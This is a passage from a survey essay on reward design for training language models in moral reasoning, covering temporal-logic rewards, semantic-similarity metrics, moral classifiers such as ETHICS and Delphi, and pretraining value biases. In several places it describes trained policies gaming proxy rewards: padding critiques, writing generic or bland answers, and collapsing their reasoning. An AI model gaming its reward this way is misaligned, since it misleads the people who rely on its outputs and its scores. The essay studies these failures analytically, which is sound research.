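- Always: if a person is in the water, the agent eventually pulls them out.

A program can translate a formula like this into a small state machine that tracks events. For the duty to rescue, the machine moves to a "rescue due" state when someone falls in and returns to its resting state when the agent pulls them out. Designers attach a reward to that second transition. For the duty not to push, they attach a penalty to a "violated" state, which the machine can never leave. Dargasz proposed deriving rewards from temporal logic in this way, following work by Camacho and colleagues, but did not test it.

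An agent breaks the rule against pushing as soon as it pushes someone, but there is no definite moment when it breaks the duty to rescue someone eventually, because even after a hundred steps of neglect it could still turn around. Death sets a deadline if the person is drowning, but if people in the water are merely stuck, the agent can put off their rescue forever without breaking the rule at any point. Designers then need to add a time limit or a bonus for speed, and the moral rule doesn't specify how large it should be.

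Dargasz expects rewards derived from temporal logic to reduce reward hacking, but notes that they may not match what a human judge means by a duty. The bridge example supports this point, because the rule "always: the agent does not push anyone" would still allow the agent onto an occupied bridge.

### Principles in plain language

*Canonical Design for Language Agents using Natural Language Reward Models* proposes a "canon", a body of law-like principles that keep the structure of formal rules but are written in ordinary language. Each principle applies only under certain conditions. A language model scores the policy's behaviour against the principles, so the reward consists of separate parts instead of one overall preference. A rubric also splits a reward into parts, but its criteria belong to a single prompt.

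For the wounded soldier, a canon might contain these two invented principles:

- If a person cannot fight, do not kill them.
- If a person may become dangerous later, prevent the danger by the least harmful means.

Answer P satisfies both principles because it proposes taking the rifle away and holding the soldier prisoner. Answer Q satisfies only the first. If the policy started writing answers like Q, designers could see which principle the answers failed to satisfy and give it more weight.

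This works only if the language model scores the principles independently. In the paper's preliminary experiments, similarly worded reward models gave highly correlated scores even when they represented different principles. The language model may have been basing its scores on much the same overall impression each time. In the extreme case, if two scores always rose and fell in exact proportion, changing their weights would make no difference to GRPO, because standardising the rewards would produce the same advantages.

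### Who describes the situation?

Formal goals also miss nuance, because a rule can be applied to a situation only after someone has described the situation in the rule's terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, each move is already labelled as cooperation or defection, and in the bridge scenario, a function returns whether there is a person on the bridge or in the water, but a moral question in free text has no such labels.

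Suppose the rule for the wounded soldier is "never kill someone who poses no threat". The rule forbids the killing if "threat" means danger at this moment, but not if it includes danger in the near future. The deontological reward from the game is even harder to apply, since it is unclear whether lying wounded counts as cooperating, or whether having fought an hour ago counts as defecting. In each case, the person or program that fills in the description has largely settled the moral question before the rule is applied.

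Formal rules also miss details that have no label. Dargasz observes that someone struggling in the water may need help sooner than someone floating calmly, but both are labeled "a person in the water". A dog would not count until somebody added a rule for animals and decided where that rule ranked. Designers can keep adding facts and rules, but only those they think of.

Reasoning is even harder to describe in this way. To tell P, Q and S apart, a program would have to identify which facts each answer treats as a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik show why this matters with an example of two people who make the same donation to Doctors Without Borders. The one who gives because people are dying "gets things right", while the one who gives to look good does not. S resembles the second donor. In Dargasz's agent, the listed reasons determine which duty it follows, so people can check them directly,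 but a language model's written reasons are not guaranteed to be the ones that determine its answer.

### Rules that people can inspect and correct

Supporters of explicit goals can accept these criticisms but point out that the mistakes are visible. Anyone who reads the deontological reward can see that it permits retaliation. Knoks and Slavkovik note that an agent trained from human feedback, by contrast, can offer no better justification than "it maximized the reward". In their survey, Tennant and colleagues add that clear rules make it easier for regulators to oversee a system and impose penalties.

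Explicit duties can also make an agent easier to repair. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the ranked agent kept going to the old spot and earned only 99 rescue rewards, although someone fell in during 396 episodes. Retraining the rescue network alone solved the problem, whereas the agent with the weighted sum needed a new weight and complete retraining. Separate parts do not always make repairs this simple, though. When Dargasz moved a person who was blocking one of two bridges, the ranked agent needed both a new filter and a new delivery network.

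The occupied bridge case shows the limits of inspection. People could read the rule against pushing, but not the network that carried it out, and the judge's corrections changed only the rule. Dargasz suggests learning the reward from the same people who correct the reasons, so that their feedback would shape both which duty the agent recognises and how it carries that duty out.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, also argue for a combination. They admit that fixed moral rewards are simple and cannot adapt to different users' preferences. They propose adding a learned reward model to respond to those preferences, while the fixed reward would keep a foundation of values that anyone could read. This is a position paper, so it remains to be shown how well the combination works.

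The result would depend heavily on how designers combined the rule with the learned model. Suppose the rule subtracts 3 points for a betrayal and the model adds 0 to 10 points for how well the answer suits the user. A betrayal that the model scores at 9 then gets 6 points, more than a loyal answer scored at 5. Capping the model's score at 2 would prevent any betrayal from outscoring a loyal answer, but the policy would get less reward for adapting to users. Designers could also apply the rule first, as a filter, and let the model rank only the answers that pass. For open-ended moral questions, the filter would still need a way to detect betrayal in an answer.

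## Can closeness in meaning to a good answer serve as the reward?

Designers can write one good answer, called the reference, and reward the policy for writing something close to it in meaning. They then don't have to describe each situation in formal terms, and an argument like P could score well without containing any of the listed words.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on moral questions with a semantic metric as the reward. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that earlier reinforcement learning on normative reasoning had used only keyword heuristics and discrete rules. The evidence on semantic rewards comes from medicine, mathematics, instruction following and other subjects, so any conclusion about moral reasoning is an inference. The experiment would be easy to set up, because the reasoning passages in Moral-Reason-QA could serve as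 references.

### From two texts to one number

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the length |u| is the square root of the sum of u's squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The embedding model computes one vector for the reference and one for each answer in the group, and each answer's reward is its cosine with the reference.

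Suppose that vectors had only three entries, that the first two recorded which considerations a text raises, and that the third recorded which side it takes. (Real entries have no such neat labels.) A reference that argues for sparing the wounded soldier has the vector (2, 2, 1), and two answers compare with it as follows:

- Same considerations, opposite side, (2, 2, −1): (4 + 4 − 1) / (3 × 3) = 0.78
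- Different considerations, same side, (2, −1, 2): (4 − 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 0.44

The answer that would kill the soldier scores higher, because the side it takes makes up only a small part of its vector.

Designers often adjust the raw cosine. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, found that all explanations in their data had similar vectors, so they took each answer's raw cosine, subtracted its cosine with an average explanation, and multiplied the result by four. The subtraction penalises text that would fit any question. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a threshold instead. With a threshold of 0.6, a cosine of 0.9 becomes (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75, and everything at or below 0.6 becomes 0, so the policy learns nothing from small differences between poor answers.

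### Matching tokens and predicting the reference

A single vector has to compress a whole argument. BERTScore compares the texts token by token instead. A network gives each token a vector that depends on its context, and a program pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Precision is the average similarity for the answer's tokens, and recall is the average for the reference's tokens. The reward usually combines them in an F1 score:

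F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that repeats one sentence of the reference might have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, for an F1 score of 0.72. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses this score as the reward for open-ended answers and gives empty answers 0.

Another kind of reward uses the policy's own probabilities instead of an embedding model. The policy writes its reasoning, a program replaces its final answer with the reference, and the policy calculates how probable each token of the reference is after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable gets a higher reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced a version called VeriFree, which uses the probability of the entire reference.

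That probability is a product of token probabilities, so one unlikely token can dominate it. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two references with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.05, 0.7, 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. *RLPR* uses the average, subtracts what the reference would score without reasoning, and sets negative results to 0. If the reference averages 0.55 after the reasoning and 0.40 without it, the reward is 0.15. Within a GRPO group, all answers to a prompt have the same score without reasoning, so subtracting it makes a difference only when the result is negative.

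### Results of training on these scores

Pappone and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam, using human tutors' explanations as references. The model also earned points for the correct answer, for the required format and for including some reasoning. Three language models then compared explanations from different versions in pairs and ranked them by Elo rating. The version trained on cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, scored 1554, against 1507 for one trained on ROUGE, which measures shared wording, 1481 for one trained with a language model as judge, and 1467 for the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, the lead over ROUGE means winning about 57% of comparisons. All three rewards led to nearly the same accuracy, about 58%, so cosine similarity improved the model's explanations, in these judges' view,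 but not its accuracy.

On more open-ended questions, semantic metrics did worse. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used GRPO on requests for explanations, essays and other long answers. Besides ROUGE and BERTScore, they tried PrefBERT, a small model that they had trained on quality ratings. GPT-4 and four of the researchers, who did not know which model had written what, rated the results from 1 to 5:

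| Reward for the three-billion-parameter model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 |

With a policy half that size, training on BERTScore lowered GPT-4's rating of the answers from 3.21 to 2.47. The policies trained on ROUGE and BERTScore tended to write generic text. For example, when asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, they defined each technology instead.

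The two experiments differ in many ways, but the references are one likely reason for the different results. Tutors wrote careful explanations of questions that have a right answer, so good explanations probably resemble one another. Li and colleagues took some of their references from casual Reddit posts, and an open-ended question can have many good answers that look nothing like the reference. Moral dilemmas are more like the open-ended questions, even when experts write the references.

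*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also found BERTScore to be a weak signal. The task was to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activity. After training on pairs of reconstructions chosen by BERTScore, BERTScore barely changed and the reconstructions kept slightly less of the gist. Training on a judge's ratings of the gist preserved much more of the content, even though BERTScore fell.

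Other policies did raise their similarity scores, but their outputs got worse in other ways. In *DP-RFT* (2026), a policy wrote synthetic texts to replace private medical abstracts. When the researchers removed a second reward and left only embedding similarity, the texts came closer to the real abstracts but were notably less useful for their intended tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques that covered the points in human critiques. It learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell. After the researchers switched to an F1 score, longer training led it to repeat identical critiques. A moral policy could exploit a recall-based reward in the same way by listing every consideration that a reference might mention.

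Reference probabilities work well when the reference is short. Yu and colleagues used them to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside mathematics and raised its average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6, slightly above the 52.6 they got with rule-based checking.

The probability of a long reference answer is tiny. If the policy gave each of about 80 tokens in Answer P a probability of one half, the probability of the whole text would be less than one in 10²³. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that VeriFree's reward taught a Llama model nothing about mathematical proofs for this reason. The model did learn when the reward was the logarithm of the probability, but it predicted the reference proofs no better than a model trained simply to copy them. Its written reasoning also shrank from 474 tokens to 9,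 which would defeat the purpose of a reward for moral reasoning. The averaged probability that Yu and colleagues use shortened the reasoning in the same way. Early in training, shorter reasoning went with higher rewards, which may have started the decline. Penalties for short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse.

### Same topic, opposite conclusion

Embedding models often treat a sentence and its negation as close in meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The model bge-large-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally.

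Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated. The models still put the negation closer in about 23% of cases when the two sentences were almost equivalent, and in about 52% when they agreed in most respects but differed in some details. A good moral answer will usually differ from the reference in more than details, so a contradiction that reuses the reference's wording could easily score higher than it.

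The problem also affects longer arguments. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested embedding models on finding arguments for or against a claim. Of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved, 39.7% were on the right topic but the wrong side, even though the query stated the side. The task was search rather than comparing two answers, but both use cosine similarity as the score.

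In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) mapped tweets that annotators had labelled with the virtues and vices of moral foundations theory. When they trained the map without the labels, no visible clusters formed, and tweets supporting fairness were mixed with tweets about cheating. A moral reward built on such a map would detect that an answer is about fairness but not whether the answer defends fairness.

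Nobody has published cosines for P, Q, R and S, so their order is a guess based on these findings. Suppose the reference is another deontological argument for sparing the soldier, worded differently from P. P would probably come first, since it shares the reference's subject and reasoning, while Q and R mostly list terms. That would clearly improve on the keyword reward, which put Q first. But Q and R differ only in whether they refuse to kill, so they should score almost the same, and both might beat S, which is about not feeling like it.

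With invented cosines of 0.85 for P, 0.74 for Q, 0.73 for R and 0.70 for S, the advantages are +1.67, −0.26, −0.44 and −0.97. Training would discourage S, the answer in favor of sparing the soldier, more than R, the answer in favor of killing.

### Good arguments that the reference leaves out

Even a metric that handled negation perfectly would penalise a good argument for the other option. A soldier might argue from duty against sparing the wounded enemy, who will soon threaten comrades the soldier has promised to protect. The argument may be wrong, but its distance from the reference answer doesn't show that it is. Nor does distance show that an answer is wrong when it spares the enemy for a reason missing from the reference. Zhang and colleagues found that high-scoring moral answers cluster together, which suggests that this problem may matter less than it seems, unless their scoring criteria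 produced the clustering.

Designers can write several references and reward closeness to the nearest one. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested a similar idea with BLEU, another measure of shared wording, and found that BLEU matched human preferences better with more references. Averaging the cosines instead would favour a bland mixture of all the references over a strong version of any one of them. If the references include arguments for both options, the metric no longer favours either one, which may suit a dilemma on which thoughtful people disagree.

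### Teaching the metric to tell sides apart

Developers can also train the embedding model on opposed pairs. In contrastive training, they show it a text together with one that should be close and one that should be far away. When Park and colleagues did this with moral labels, the model clearly separated virtues from vices. Fairness was still closer to cheating than to harm, which makes sense because fairness and cheating concern the same subject.

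Sparacino and colleagues cut their error rate from 39.7% to 2% by training on arguments for opposite sides of the same claim. But the model then gave too little weight to the topic. On another set of arguments, the share that took the right side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. They reduced this problem in their largest model by adding off-topic arguments to the training data, along with rewritten arguments that kept most of the wording but switched sides. The smaller models could not be improved this way without bringing back errors about sides.

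A simpler method is to write a reference for each side and subtract an answer's cosine with the opposing reference from its cosine with the preferred one. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) describes an early system that judged actions similarly, by comparing a question such as whether one should murder with two opposite answers. Applied to the three-entry vectors above, with (2, 2, −1) as the opposing reference, the method correctly ranks the answer that kills (−0.22) below the one that spares the soldier for different reasons (+0.44). But the preferred reference itself gets only 0.22, while a bare verdict with no considerations, (0, 0, 1), gets 0.67. A policy could raise this reward by dropping its arguments and stating its decision more forcefully.

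### Checking the decision separately

Designers can use an action-level reward for the choice and the semantic metric only for the reasoning. Adding An and Du's +3 and −1 to the invented cosines gives P an advantage of +0.63, Q +0.56, S +0.54 and R −1.73. The policy now learns to spare the soldier, but hardly learns to prefer P's argument. In a group of only P, Q and S, the decision reward cancels out and the advantages become +1.37, −0.37 and −1.00, so the policy would learn most of its reasoning from unanimous groups. The keyword reward did the most harm in those groups. A semantic metric might help there, provided designers apply it only to answers that make the labelled choice.

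Checking the decision would not catch a contradiction in the reasons, such as S's remark that duty has nothing to do with it. A model trained to detect contradictions between texts could help. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) tries a reward for not contradicting the reference as an alternative to embedding similarity. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines similarity, a contradiction check and matching names in a weighted sum, and rewards answers that score above a threshold. But high similarity can then offset a contradiction. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an answer with a similarity of 0.95, a consistency score of 0 and perfectly matching names gets 0.77, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. Rejecting every answer that contradicts the reference would avoid this, but would also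 reject good answers that disagree with it.

PrefBERT learns which differences from a reference answer matter. It was trained on about 19,000 rated examples to predict an answer's quality from the answer and the reference together, so its scores depend on the raters' judgments as well as the reference. People judged 51% of the answers from a policy trained with PrefBERT to be good, compared with 41% for a policy trained with BERTScore and 38% for the starting model.

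## What do moral classifiers and reward models learn from their training data?

PrefBERT needs a reference answer to compare with, but other learned evaluators work without one. Developers train them on moral judgments that people or language models have already made, then use them to score new answers. A classifier learns from single texts with labels such as "wrong" and "not wrong", and it outputs the probability of each label. A reward model usually learns from pairs of texts in which an annotator has marked one as better. Training adjusts its scores to reduce

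loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here r is the score of a text, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the better text scores 2 points higher, the probability is σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13.

Neither procedure includes an explanation of why an act is wrong, so the evaluator learns whatever features of the text predict the judgments. Its standard therefore depends on who made those judgments and which cases they considered.

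### Training on clear cases

Several moral evaluators have learned from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It covers justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In each commonsense scenario, a narrator describes their own action, and the label records whether it was clearly wrong. Crowdworkers wrote the short scenarios, and the longer ones come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

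To keep only cases on which people agreed, the researchers discarded scenarios that divided their annotators, required 95% agreement among at least 100 voters for the Reddit posts, and avoided topics such as mercy killing. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, but annotators in India gave the same commonsense label 93.9% of the time.

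ETHICS would have excluded the wounded soldier dilemma. A classifier trained on the dataset has to extrapolate from easy cases to dilemmas like this one, and its confidence does not reliably show when it is extrapolating. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether classifiers were less certain about contentious Reddit posts than about clear ones. Given one post of each kind, the best model, RoBERTa-large, was less certain about the contentious one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

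The names of the parts are also broader than what the labels cover. The labels in the deontology part mark whether an excuse is reasonable or whether a task belongs to someone's role. In one example, a person who has been asked to walk a dog replies that the neighbors don't walk theirs. A classifier could do well on such examples without having learned much about the duty not to kill.

For utilitarianism, the researchers used the loss above to train a model on pairs of experiences, so that it would predict which was more pleasant. The model scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at only 11.5. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. The model was small by today's standards, but its errors illustrate a general risk. Pairwise training teaches a model to make comparisons like those in its data, and a policy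 may write texts that are very different from the ones compared there.

### A conscience for text adventures

An early attempt to turn such a classifier into a training signal came from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* They annotated 25 text adventure games from the 1980s so that every harmful act had a severity from 1 to 3. Their agents never saw these annotations during ordinary training. Instead, a program put "I" in front of each action the agent was considering and a full stop after it, producing sentences like "I attack the butler." RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS, scored each sentence for immorality. Any score above a threshold raised a flag, which lowered the value of the action:

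Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 × flag(a)

Q(c, a) is the agent's estimate of the points it will eventually earn by taking action a in situation c. The flag is 1 or 0, and a penalty of 10 effectively bans the action. The researchers also tried subtracting the classifier's raw probability, putting a penalty of 0.5 into the game's reward, and replacing the classifier with their own annotations:

| Source of the moral signal | How the agent used it | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
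|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Flag lowers the action's value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier | Raw probability lowers the action's value | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier | Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Annotations | Flag lowers the action's value | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Annotations | Penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The flag reduced immorality by 39%. The paper's text also gives 64%, which does not match its table. About half of the total reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and immorality rose in three others. Progress hardly changed, but the agents completed less than 4% of a game, so they had little progress to lose.

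The threshold helped because the classifier was unreliable. It had 90.4% accuracy on the ordinary ETHICS commonsense test but only 63.4% on a harder version, and subtracting its raw probability let every small error affect the agent's choices. Lowering the action's value also worked better than a penalty in the reward, since an agent can learn from a penalty only after it commits a harmful act. But because a reward comes after the act, it can account for the consequences. The classifier in these experiments read only the action, so it could not distinguish an attack on a harmless butler from self-defence.

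Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained separate classifiers for wrongs such as killing, deception and stealing, and added them to already trained game-playing agents without retraining the agents. When the classifier and the original agent had equal weight, the agent's ethical violation score fell from 162 to 100, on a scale where random play scores 100. Its share of the available game points fell from 29.7% to 15.6%. When the classifier had all the weight, the agent earned 11.9% of the points, about the same as random play. An agent trained with a penalty from older classifiers earned 27.7%, with a violation score of 106.

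Discouraging one kind of wrongdoing could also encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered deception as the alternative to violence. A reward for a single value may therefore seem to work while the policy violates another value that nobody is scoring.

When a wrong is rare, a classifier trained to detect it can raise mostly false alarms. The game data contained about 100 examples of killing and nearly 20,000 without it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the killings and wrongly flags 10% of the other actions. It would raise about 90 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones, so using it as a reward would mostly punish harmless behavior.

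### Delphi and the average opinion

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments and includes part of ETHICS. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, its judgments matched the annotators' 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

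Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that accuracy of this kind is not moral knowledge. They recalled a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. Averaging works for an ox because someone can weigh it, but moral questions have no such measurement, and the majority has often been wrong about them, as it was about slavery. They also argued that moral views develop through debate, whereas nobody can argue with a model's verdict or hold the model responsible.

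They also had doubts about the data. Much of it came from Reddit, and in the source datasets that described their annotators, most were white and lived in the United States. Some of the judgments were not about morality. For example, Delphi's output was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answered that Delphi is descriptive, meaning it predicts how people judge. They placed it within the philosopher John Rawls's account of moral reasoning, in which people sometimes revise a theory to fit common moral judgments and sometimes reject a common judgment because it conflicts with justice. Delphi supplies only the common judgments, and a complete system would also need principles to constrain them. They also argued that an imperfect moral sense may be better than none, because AI systems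 already make decisions with moral consequences.

This is a reasonable defence of Delphi as a survey instrument, but Talat and colleagues argued that any model that issues verdicts also prescribes. Their argument is strongest when the verdict is used as a reward, because training then makes the policy more likely to write whatever the average annotator would approve of. If most annotators in a country at war thought that soldiers should kill wounded enemies, Answer P would lose reward for disagreeing, however good its argument. *JETHICS* (2025), which presents a Japanese dataset in the style of ETHICS, cites Talat and colleagues and warns that its labels do not necessarily show which actions are morally correct.

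### One policy for each moral value

Designers can score moral values separately instead of using a single verdict on right and wrong. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), Dognin, Rios and colleagues trained one classifier for each of the five moral foundations. They then made five copies of a language model with 12 billion parameters and trained each copy with PPO against a different classifier, using the probability that the classifier assigned to its "good" class as the reward. Another model combined the five copies' answers to suit a user's moral profile.

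On 5,000 new questions, the average probabilities rose as follows:

| Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Sanctity | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% |
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% |

These results come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards, so they show that training raised the proxy reward on unseen questions, but not that the answers became more caring or more loyal.

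This gap matters because the researchers labeled neutral judgments as good, along with positive ones. The classifier therefore rewards an answer for not violating a value, whether or not it upholds that value. A policy asked about the wounded soldier could say that the question is difficult and that people disagree about it. That answer harms and betrays nobody, so it could plausibly score high for both care and loyalty. Separating neutral from positive judgments would remove the incentive to give bland answers, and human readers could check whether the trained policies had learned to give them.

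### Reward models for separate theories

The evaluators described so far learned from human judgments. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce both the arguments and the preferences. For each of the five parts of ETHICS, they collected pairs of justifications, mainly from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 2. Gemini then chose the justification that was more persuasive and better fitted that part's moral theory. They trained a small reward model, with 410 million parameters, on each theory's preferences.

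Gemini judged its own text against Llama's, and the test of the reward models did not correct for this. In every test pair, the Gemini text counted as the right choice and the Llama text as the wrong one. The reported accuracies were 85.7% for commonsense morality, 69.4% for deontology and 64.1% for utilitarianism. A reward model could reach these accuracies by recognising Gemini's style.

For justice and virtue ethics, the reward models mostly chose the Llama texts over the Gemini texts. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues noticed that the Llama texts were more detailed and reversed the scores, which changed the figure for justice from 6.3% to 93.8%. If these two reward models learned to reward detail, a policy could score well by writing more.

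The team then fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a Google language model, on ETHICS examples and used PPO to train a separate policy for each theory. The table gives each policy's accuracy on the human labels. The last column shows how often the theory's reward model scored the PPO policy's answer above the fine-tuned policy's answer.

| Theory | Original model | After fine-tuning | After PPO | PPO wins over fine-tuning |
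|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 29.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 25.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 15.3% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 48.4% |

PPO removed nearly all of the gains from fine-tuning, and a variant that took its rewards from a prompted language model did no better. The 96.9% figure for utilitarianism is inflated because the position of the options revealed the label.

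The last column suggests that this is not reward hacking, though Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues call it that. Hacking would have raised the proxy reward, but the reward models usually scored the PPO policies below the fine-tuned ones. Another of the researchers' observations may be a better explanation. The reward models scored even well-reasoned answers only 0 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may have left too little difference between good and bad answers for this policy to learn from. The experiment therefore shows little about whether a policy can learn a moral theory from a reward model, since this one did not learn to give the answers its reward models scored higher.

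### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so its training data includes more than preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much that earlier training still affects the reward model's scores.

They ask a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, so they don't have to choose which answers to test. The ranking shows what the model rewards most and least. Earlier work applied this method to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama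 ranked "Freedom" highest.

To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored only words from two psychological dictionaries to keep the computation manageable. One dictionary lists words for agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and for communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

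This does not mean that Llama-based models value freedom above love, because their ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. In the other dictionary, which covers moral foundations, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences were expected to reverse when the question was about the worst thing, but only the difference for care did.

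The researchers found the same split between agency and communion in the underlying language models, before anyone had turned them into reward models. They compared how probable each model considered every possible reply:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama, respectively, give a token. If Gemma gives a word 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the score is 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35. The first factor, the average of p and q, keeps scores near zero for tokens that both models almost never use, whose probabilities can differ a thousandfold with little effect on the output. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

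### How much preference data can change

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training and narrowed until about a third of the way through, but the rest of the training did not close it.

In experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it took about 100,000 to offset most of it. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and it still differed from the others after training on 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also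 have preserved the base model's values.

These tests use single words, and a reward model that ranks "freedom" highly may not favour a whole argument about freedom. However, the first study using the method found similar patterns in longer replies. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, so the effect on a policy's moral reasoning is an inference.

Even a small leaning in the base model could have a large effect, though. Suppose designers want a reward that is neutral between moral outlooks, and four equally good answers recommend sparing the wounded soldier, two by appealing to his freedom and two by appealing to compassion. If the base model's leaning adds 0.1 to the rewards for the first two, the rewards are 5.1, 5.1, 5.0 and 5.0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Random errors of this size would tend to cancel out over many groups, but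 the leaning pushes the policy toward arguments from freedom each time.

Balanced preference data is therefore not enough to make a reward neutral. Averaging reward models from different families would not necessarily make it neutral either. Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion compared with Llama, so an average of the three would also lean that way. The experiments measure how far models differ from one another, and there is no neutral model to measure them against. Designers have to decide what neutrality means, for example that equally well-argued answers from different outlooks should get equal scores, and then test the reward model on such answers. Accuracy on a general benchmark will not reveal the problem, since all ten reward models did well on one.

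### Moral labels without human annotators

Some researchers try to use the knowledge already in base models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had base models label moral scenarios without any human labels to learn from. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them. It looks for a set in which each label is easy to predict from the others and no two labels contradict each other (for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A").

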